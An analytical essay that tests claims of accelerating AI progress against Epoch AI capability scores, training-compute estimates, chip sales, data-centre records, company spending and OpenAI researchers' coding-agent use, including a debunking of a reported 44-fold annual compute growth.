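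Epoch AI's first analysis estimated that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent, with a break in October 2024. A fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 89 is a much larger acceleration, 120 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because Epoch AI used METR's old task suite, which gives a less steep trend. For a forecast of the next few months, the rate since 2023 or 2024 is probably better than the rate since 2019, because there is strong evidence that growth changed. The choice between doubling times of 131 and 89 days is much less certain, and it changes a one-year forecast by a factor of 2.5.

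### Anthropic's steeper slope

Anthropic also tracks its own models with a version of the ECI. It introduced the method in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and combines internal and public benchmarks, as hugobowne describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The speed-up it reported in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, grew during 2026. It reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

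METR's figure of 1.9 times is the ratio of two slopes, which Globaia gives as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The latest part of the series includes three unreleased models, whose training, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished between July and October 2026.

METR's confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and was 1.4 with models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. If Anthropic trailed the leading companies in 2025, some of its rapid progress since then was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely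 to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could also distort the estimate.

Epoch AI's public scores give some support to the lower figure. Straight lines fitted separately to the scores of record-setting reasoning models rise by 14 points a year up to August 2025 and by 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, which is 1.3 times as fast. The difference is 2.1 standard errors. With only 13 models, it would have to be about 2.3 to be statistically significant, even if the date of the change had been chosen before looking at the data. Public data up to June 2026 were therefore compatible with a second acceleration but did not establish one.

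Anthropic's analysis concerns a later date and only one company, so it does not change the finding about 2024, but it does affect what to expect next. Globaia relays an argument from the publication Scheme that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. If today's pace holds, progress in 2027 would equal about two years of progress at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model of the feedback loop, it would equal four to five years.

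### The revised index

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model. It did so to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*. Neither reason is evidence against the acceleration of 2024, but no one can say whether its size or date has changed until the curves are refitted to the new scores.

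Globaia's November chart gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Epoch AI's September trend predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the score looks like the start of another acceleration. But the same chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's September data had 126 for the original version and 122 for the June 2023 version. The chart may use revised scores or a different version of the model. Only two scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, are fixed by definition, so a revision can stretch the scale above and below them. Scoring Fable 5.2 and its predecessors with the same method would show how much of the six-point gap is progress.

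## Testing claims that training compute has taken off

Public data on training compute goes back to the 1950s, and people have announced several breaks in the trend. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate many of the data points.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, prefers to count operations. A neural network consists of weighted connections, and the weights are its parameters. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, for a total of six:

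training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

If a developer reveals the hardware instead, analysts can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reported that its ImageGPT model took the equivalent of 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

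When a developer reveals neither, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are poor evidence of a break in the trend because better algorithms also raise scores, so faster algorithmic progress could look like faster growth in compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

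Each database entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90 per cent interval. The table gives these intervals in doublings. It also applies the earlier rule for waiting times to a rise from fivefold to tenfold growth a year, assuming one new model a quarter and a line fitted on its own.

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Standard deviation in doublings | Years to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
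| Confident | 3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Likely | 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

More models per quarter would shorten the wait, but by less than if the estimates were independent, because many share the same assumptions about chip use. Models also differ in size for reasons unrelated to the trend, which adds scatter. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, with a central figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an interval from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

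### Which models to count

The slope also depends on which models the analyst puts on the chart. A notable model, in Epoch AI's database, is one that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost over a million dollars to develop or mattered historically. A frontier model is one of the ten largest by training compute at its release. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to several such groups, all with data up to May of that year:

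| Models | Start of period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Over three years, compute grows 69-fold at the first rate and 857-fold at the third. Someone who used all notable models before 2017 and only language models afterwards would find a dramatic break, much of it caused by the change in which models were counted.

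The training compute of language models grew so quickly because it started far below that of the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020. Once it had caught up, it could no longer grow faster than the frontier, and Epoch AI found that growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Narrowing the sample further to OpenAI's five main GPT models gives growth of 10.9-fold a year, with an interval from 4 to 63.

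The size of the top group has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI tried every size from 5 to 20 and got rates between 5.15 and 5.44. It defined frontier models as the top five in early 2025 and now uses the top ten, but this change should barely affect the estimate.

Charts of record-holders are more sensitive to individual errors. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's data to plot the largest estimate to date for each month. If one model's compute is overestimated, the line can jump by several doublings and then stay flat for years, until another model passes the mistaken record.

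### OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the first widely known claim of a takeoff. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. A doubling time of two years, the usual figure for Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

OpenAI fitted one line to 15 systems that were well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. In an addendum, it added older systems going back to 1959, across which training compute had doubled about every two years, and concluded that there were two eras with a break around 2012. It took that date from the chart and did not formally test for a break.

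OpenAI made the individual estimates carefully, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three and, where possible, both counting operations and working from the hardware. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that starts the series, the two methods differed by only 7 per cent. But the end of the series depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than a two-hundredth as much. The lower figure may leave out the simulated games that supplied AlphaGo Zero's training data, though Epoch AI does not give this as the reason.

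The higher of these figures gives a doubling time of 3.3 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the lower one gives 5.8 months. Early growth was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet in Epoch AI's table, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. That estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI knew only that the production version needed between 10 and 100 times the compute of the research version, and it multiplied by 32 as a compromise. Multiplying by 100 or 10 instead gives doubling times of about 3.1 or 4.0 months, so the pace up to 2016 was probably close to what OpenAI reported.

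Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. In July 2018, Carey pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI had also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown nearly 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data, found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and argued that growth had stalled.

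The apparent stall was partly due to the same extreme point, AlphaGo Zero, which made growth look faster when the series ended with it and slower when later growth was measured from it. Compute rose 47-fold in the 44 months from Google's translation system to GPT-3, doubling about every eight months, so growth had slowed but not stopped.

### Three eras of computing

In 2022, a larger data set offered a different account of both the rapid growth and the stall. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards and fitted separate lines to three groups:

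| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, from late 2015 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The change around 2010 is the best-supported break in the record. The growth rate rose from about 0.6 doublings a year to 2.1. If it had stayed at the old rate, models in 2022 would have used several hundred thousand times less compute. Tenfold errors in the older estimates cannot explain a gap that large. The break is still hard to date. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump at the transition, and starting the new era in 2010 or 2012 made almost no difference to their results.

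The third era has much weaker support. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition, then justified the choice with a threshold for how far a model's training compute exceeded that of other models of its time. A threshold like this picks out a high group from any wide scatter of points, even if all the points follow one trend. They acknowledged that the data allowed other interpretations and that they were not confident in the distinction. They also thought the slower growth of the large models might be noise, because there were so few.

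The new grouping explained why earlier results disagreed. OpenAI had fitted one line to both ordinary models and a few very large ones that appeared near the end of its period, which made the line steeper. Lyzhov had started from one of those very large models. Among the ordinary models, Sevilla and colleagues found the same growth rate before and after 2016.

Later models used more compute than the large-scale trend predicted. The fitted line had reached 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022. At one doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁴ when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁴ when Google's Gemini Ultra came out that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are about ten times higher, at 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but Gemini Ultra is also far above the line. The slow growth rate had been fitted to a small group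 of models, several of which were unusually large for their date.

### Epoch AI's reanalysis in 2024

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 estimates of training compute for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It used them to compare a steady exponential with three alternatives: a change of slope, a change of slope with a jump, and a hyperbola. It chose break dates by the BIC and required at least ten models on each side of a break. It also tested how well each curve predicted the compute of models left out of the fit, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

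For all notable models, the steady exponential had the best BIC, by 2.7 points over the hyperbola and 6.2 over a change of slope. This result is not decisive, because the change of slope did better in 42 per cent of the resamples. The change could have come anywhere from late 2013 to late 2023, and growth after it could have been anywhere from 3.9-fold to 107,000-fold a year. The upper figure comes from resamples in which the segment after the change contained only a few months of models. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

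Data from newer models alone did not settle whether growth had sped up. Training compute had grown an estimated 4.4-fold a year since February 2022, close to the long-run rate, but even with more than two years of new data, the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, or 0.6 to 3.6 doublings a year.

For the ten largest models at release, the tests showed a slowdown. A change of slope around January 2018 improved the BIC by 38 points and was preferred in every resample. Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the improvement fell to 21 points, but the change of slope was still preferred every time. The two Go programs affected the size of the slowdown. Growth after the break was 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them, or 4.8-fold if the curve could also jump at the break.

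Epoch AI offered a possible cause without much confidence. Before 2018, researchers' experiments were small relative to the available computers, so they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the summary of recent growth in training compute and checked it against the largest models. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the date of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by that of Gemini Ultra, while fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. These figures are close to the estimates for the two models, but the data behind the recommended rate already included both. A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3, when compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating at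 those rates gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ lies between them, but the higher figure is nearly nine times the lower.

The recommendation has since passed one test. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the compute used for Gemini Ultra 19 months earlier, a growth rate of 4.3 times a year. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, equivalent to doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months. That range includes the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models since 2010.

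### The missing models of 2026

A break in 2026 could easily go unseen, because the leading closed models of that year appear to have no public compute estimates. Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in November, but the announcement gives no training compute for either. Epoch AI's compute series also seems to stop before 2026. It reports that the trend line for the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At five times a year, that rise would take 5.7 years, so a trend line starting in January 2020 would end in the autumn of 2025.

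The missing models are probably among the largest. A chart of record-holders would therefore stay flat after Grok 4 whether training runs had stopped growing or developers had stopped disclosing them. A fitted line would be affected less, but smaller models with published details would pull down its most recent end.

Even new estimates might not help much. If growth rose from fivefold to tenfold a year immediately after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁷, a difference of 1.4 doublings. A speculative estimate can be off by almost five doublings in either direction, so one such estimate would be weak evidence for either rate.

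A slowdown could go unnoticed for the same reason, and one possible cause is a limit on the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier training runs had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If durations stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. If they didn't, growth would slow by about half a doubling a year, and detecting the change would take four to five years with one confident estimate a quarter.

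### A reported rise of 44 times a year

In May 2026, a trade publication reported a break easily large enough to stand out from this noise. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) said Epoch AI had found that median frontier training compute grew by a factor of about 44 a year between 2023 and 2026, up from 3.8 a year between 2010 and 2022. It called this "a structural break in the growth curve" and warned that companies were using outdated figures to plan for regulation.

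The article's wording is inconsistent. Its opening says compute is growing "44 times faster" than before 2023, which is a different claim from 44-fold growth every year. A longer companion article, Tech Jack Solutions' *The 44x Problem* (2026), divides 44 by 3.8 and concludes that growth is more than 11 times as fast. The correct comparison is between the logarithms of the two factors. Growth of 44-fold a year is 5.5 doublings, and 3.8-fold is 1.9, so growth would be 2.8 times as fast. That would still be a large break from the earlier trend, with compute doubling every 2.2 months.

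Compounding the growth rate of 44 times a year shows that it can't be right. Over three years, it would multiply compute by 44³, or about 85,000. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would give 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 3,400 times the estimate for Grok 4.

That comparison is a little unfair because Grok 4 came out in 2025. By its release date, 28 months after GPT-4, the claimed rate would have given 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still about 270 times Grok 4's estimated compute. The actual rise from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 25-fold, or a factor of four a year. Even if GPT-4's true compute were at the bottom of the 90 per cent interval, Grok 4's would have to be nine times its estimate to close the gap.

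The article refers to the median frontier model. A median can rise faster than the maximum while smaller models catch up, but it can't exceed the maximum. If the median had grown 85,000-fold to reach Grok 4's level by 2026, it would have been 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2023, a fiftieth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Even if the median model in 2026 were an undisclosed one with ten times Grok 4's training compute, the 2023 median would still have been well below GPT-3.

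The world's chips set another limit. Assume, generously, that there were 50 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than 30 times the capacity of the largest known data centre. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Assume also that all of them worked on one model for a whole year and achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed:

5 × 10⁷ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

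A single run of 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP would therefore have occupied every AI chip in the world for about 16 months. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity, and that they need much of their share to serve customers.

Epoch AI's summary of its findings and its dashboard of trends both give growth of five times a year since 2020, and neither includes the figure of 44. Tech Jack Solutions noted that it had "no working source URL available" for any of the figures it attributed to Epoch AI.

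The same articles reported that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act imposes extra duties, had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in twelve days. They suggested that new releases or a change of method caused the jump. But according to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI had already counted over 30 such models by June 2025. The figure of 12 was probably an error or a count of a narrower category, so this jump, too, isn't evidence of a sudden change in training.

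A missing decimal point may explain the 44. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that training compute had grown 4.4 times a year since February 2022. A footnote gives the same central estimate for 2010 to 2022, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.3, and the articles give 3.8 as the growth rate for those years. A writer could have mistaken the bottom of the interval for the central estimate and dropped the decimal point from the newer 4.4. This is conjecture, and neither Epoch AI nor Tech Jack Solutions appears to have confirmed it. If it is right, the supposed structural break came from comparing 4.4 with 3.8, a difference of 0.2 doublings a year.

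## Checking a compute takeoff against chips, data centres and spending

A developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but the run still needs chips, electricity, a building and money. The companies that supply these things report at least part of what they sell. If training compute has taken off, chip sales, data centres and spending should have grown faster too.

These series rarely share the same error. A wrong guess about a model's parameters does not affect Nvidia's revenue. If chance produces a false break in 5 per cent of series, two independent series will both show one only 0.25 per cent of the time. The series here are not fully independent, because Epoch AI compiles most of them and usually converts chips to H100-equivalents in the same way.

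World chip sales can also miss a takeoff at a single company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation. A company can outgrow the world total by taking a larger share of it, but only until it has everything:

years until then = log₂(1/share)/(company's growth rate − world's growth rate)

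If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold a year while the world's tripled, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world after 1.9 years. Until then, chip sales would not have to speed up.

### Chip sales after the surge of 2023

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it estimated growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The newer rate lies outside the earlier interval, but the two results don't conflict. The January estimate averages the sixfold surge of 2023 with the slower growth around it, and Epoch calculated the interval by assuming a constant growth rate throughout.

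Nvidia's sales show how much the choice of period matters. The table gives average yearly growth in H100-equivalents sold, calculated from the first and last quarter of each period in the data that Epoch AI published in January:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.9-fold |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.5-fold |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023 | 5.8-fold |
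| Fourth quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.6-fold |

Sales barely grew during 2022, so starting half a year earlier cuts the rate from 3.5 to 2.9. An analyst who started at the end of 2023 would have found roughly October's rate nine months sooner.

The January figure may have had two other problems. The last quarter of 2025 was incomplete, because the company accounts behind it ended in October or early November. A line fitted to the quarterly totals rises 3.9-fold a year without that quarter and 3.4-fold with it, so the published fit may have included it. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, and these companies supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year, so adding them lifts the series by 0.4 doublings. Epoch AI expected little effect on the growth rate because the three companies made up less than 10 per cent of production.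 That is true of total sales up to then, but Epoch AI fitted its line to quarterly sales.

In October, Epoch AI also found some evidence, though not statistically significant, that growth had slowed further since 2024. Sales may have been in a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had booked no revenue from it by the end of July.

Nvidia's quarterly growth from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 had a standard deviation of about 0.15 doublings. If such shocks persist, the earlier formula for a random walk implies that detecting a slowdown from 2.5-fold to twofold growth a year would take nearly seven years. Detecting a doubling of the growth rate, to about sixfold a year, would take two quarters. Six quarterly changes give only a rough estimate of the noise, but a takeoff should show up in chip sales much sooner than a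 mild slowdown would.

### Estimating chip sales from revenue

Most companies don't disclose how many AI chips they sell. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the estimates for Nvidia start from the revenue that it reports each quarter for data-centre computing. Epoch AI subtracts the 1 to 5 per cent that it attributes to software and cloud services, and uses Nvidia's comments on its earnings to divide the rest among chip models. For each model,

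chips sold = revenue from that model/average price

A billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each. At $37,000 each, it buys about 27,000 of the newer B200s, which have the computing power of 68,000 H100s. A mistake about the mix of models can therefore distort an estimate of computing power even if the revenue figure is exact.

Prices are another source of error, especially for 2023, when H100s were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that one sold for $27,000 to $35,000 that year. That range could move the estimate by about 0.2 doublings either way, which is far too little to explain a sixfold rise.

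Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates, which were 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Because Epoch AI counted too few of the newer, more powerful chips, it probably understated recent growth a little.

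Totals like these limit the size of an error but don't show when the chips were sold. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a programming error that had made its estimates of Nvidia's prices too high and its chip counts too low. Correcting the error pushed estimated Hopper sales above the disclosed total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and its cumulative count ended up almost the same.

The dates are least reliable for Amazon's Trainium2 chip, because the estimates depend mainly on a disclosed total. Epoch AI estimates 125,000 chips in each quarter of 2024 and 425,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2025. That jump, repeated every quarter for a year, would be 134-fold growth, but it comes from the way Epoch AI spread the total over time.

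Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom, which supplies the chips, by a price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Once outside companies such as Anthropic buy TPUs, Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price paid by all customers, so measured spending on TPUs could jump without any additional chips.

### Broadcom's doubled quarter

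According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice what it had shipped in the second quarter, measured by computing power. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, which would be a takeoff.

But the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent. The rest of the increase in computing power came from a shift to more powerful chips, which raised the average per chip by 21 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for 72 per cent of the doubling and the more powerful chips for 28 per cent. If the quarter's pace continued for a year, growth in the number of chips alone would raise total computing power 7.4-fold.

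The shift to stronger chips can't continue at this rate without newer TPU models. The average TPU shipped in the third quarter had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 of a TPUv7. The totals are rounded, and the shipments may already include a newer chip, but replacing older models with the TPUv7 can add little more computing power per chip.

The doubling looks much less unusual in year-on-year terms. In Epoch AI's January data, TPU sales were 0.63 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.80 million in the third, so sales grew 1.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and 2.5-fold in the year to the third. Epoch AI may have revised the 2025 figures since, but the doubling looks like a strong quarter after a weak spell, and it brought yearly growth back to the industry's usual rate.

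At 16-fold growth a year, Broadcom would ship 32 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027 alone, more than the total of about 20 million that the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Nvidia's sales show that such swings are normal. Its annualised growth was 4.9-fold in the last quarter of 2024, when the B200 arrived, and 1.6-fold in the second quarter of 2025. Growth averaged 2.6-fold a year over the six quarters to the third quarter of 2025.

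### The largest data centres and supercomputers

The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, but the record moves in steps. Between December 2025 and February 2026 it rose from 470,000 to 490,000 H100-equivalents, a pace of about 1.3-fold a year. Twenty-four days later it reached 690,000, a pace of about 180-fold a year. Both short-term rates depend on when two or three buildings opened.

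Unlike most series, this one extends into the future, because data centres take a long time to build. In a mid-2026 version of the data, the planned record was 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. Doubling every seven months from July 2026 would give 6.5 million by January 2028. The plans are well below that and show no sign of a takeoff in 2027, but growth won't necessarily slow, since companies may announce more sites or expand the ones they have.

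*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, their power requirements every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar about 1.26-fold. If performance per dollar keeps growing at that rate, a company that wants ten times as much computing power each year has to increase its spending eightfold each year.

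### Company spending and rented chips

Spending is a partial check on chip sales because it comes from the buyers' accounts instead of the sellers'. Capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has grown by a steady 70 per cent a year, and Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power grows 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

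The 1 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this expenditure had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. The 26 June issue forecast that it would exceed the companies' operating cash flow by the end of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors. Total AI capital expenditure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, so an eightfold increase would bring it to nearly 8 per cent.

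Individual companies can grow faster. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, because its chips also became more efficient. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

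Anthropic's spending appears to have grown faster than that in its latest quarters. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third. That is a 3.3-fold rise in half a year, equivalent to 11-fold a year. But in between, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter. Subtracting the full rent leaves about $6.2 billion of third-quarter spending, which implies growth of 4.3-fold a year.

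This correction is rough, because Anthropic may not have paid the full rent in that quarter. But renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic chips that xAI already had, so it added nothing to the world total. Rising prices also increase spending without adding compute. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on a GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

### How fast supply can respond

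Epoch AI estimates that the lead time for new compute grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in a company's investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | one to two years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | two to three years |
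| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | two years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | four to five years |

A company can therefore increase its compute suddenly by renting more, but the world's chip factories and data centres can't expand as quickly. Anyone who claims that world supply has taken off should usually be able to point to factories or construction projects that companies began at least a year earlier, although some projects are faster, such as the first phase of Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days.

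Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of compute soon and to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. At the time, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It later grew threefold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet, although OpenAI could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing supply.

The delay between selling chips and using them can also create a false jump in compute growth. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. If buyers cut the delay from two quarters to one, the capacity in use would jump by 0.4 doublings without any extra sales. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the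 year.

### One year of sales in different units

The same chips can show very different growth depending on how an analyst counts them. These are Nvidia's sales in the third quarters of two successive years, calculated from Epoch AI's January data:

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97-fold |
| Estimated price | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.7-fold |
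| Rated power | 0.66 gigawatts | 1.27 gigawatts | 1.9-fold |
| 8-bit computing power in H100-equivalents | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9-fold |

The number of chips fell slightly because buyers switched to Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s. The totals also depend on whether a Blackwell package, which contains two pieces of silicon, counts as one chip or two. Huang counted two when he gave sales as 6 million, while Epoch AI counts one and gets 3 million.

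None of these units measures how many AI agents the chips can run. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and often exchange data with other chips, so a faster processor helps only if memory and connections keep up. By Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

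Agent capacity doubles 2.2 times a year and 8-bit computing power 1.4 times. If an analyst charted 8-bit computing power up to a certain date and agent capacity after it, the growth rate would appear to jump by about 60 per cent on that date. Agent capacity is the better measure of how much work AI systems can do, but its growth isn't evidence that training compute has taken off.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

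The fastest growth claimed in autumn 2026 was in the use of AI rather than the supply of compute. The claim concerned coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 5 October that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents had recently been doubling about every month, "according to breakpoint fits".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the tenth who used them most were using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so they don't show what it spends. The investor Tunguz puts the median for late March at $14. Going from $14 to $600 takes 5.4 doublings, which in under five months is one every 26 days.

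Growth was uneven, though. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart on which the median reached about $150 in June, stayed between $150 and $165 into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, at least part of the rise was a level jump.

A line fitted across a jump gives a growth rate that depends on how much of the flat period it includes. The rise from $160 to $600 is 1.9 doublings, or one about every three weeks if measured over six weeks and about every six weeks if measured from early June to late August. A breakpoint fit has the same problem if its last segment consists mostly of the jump.

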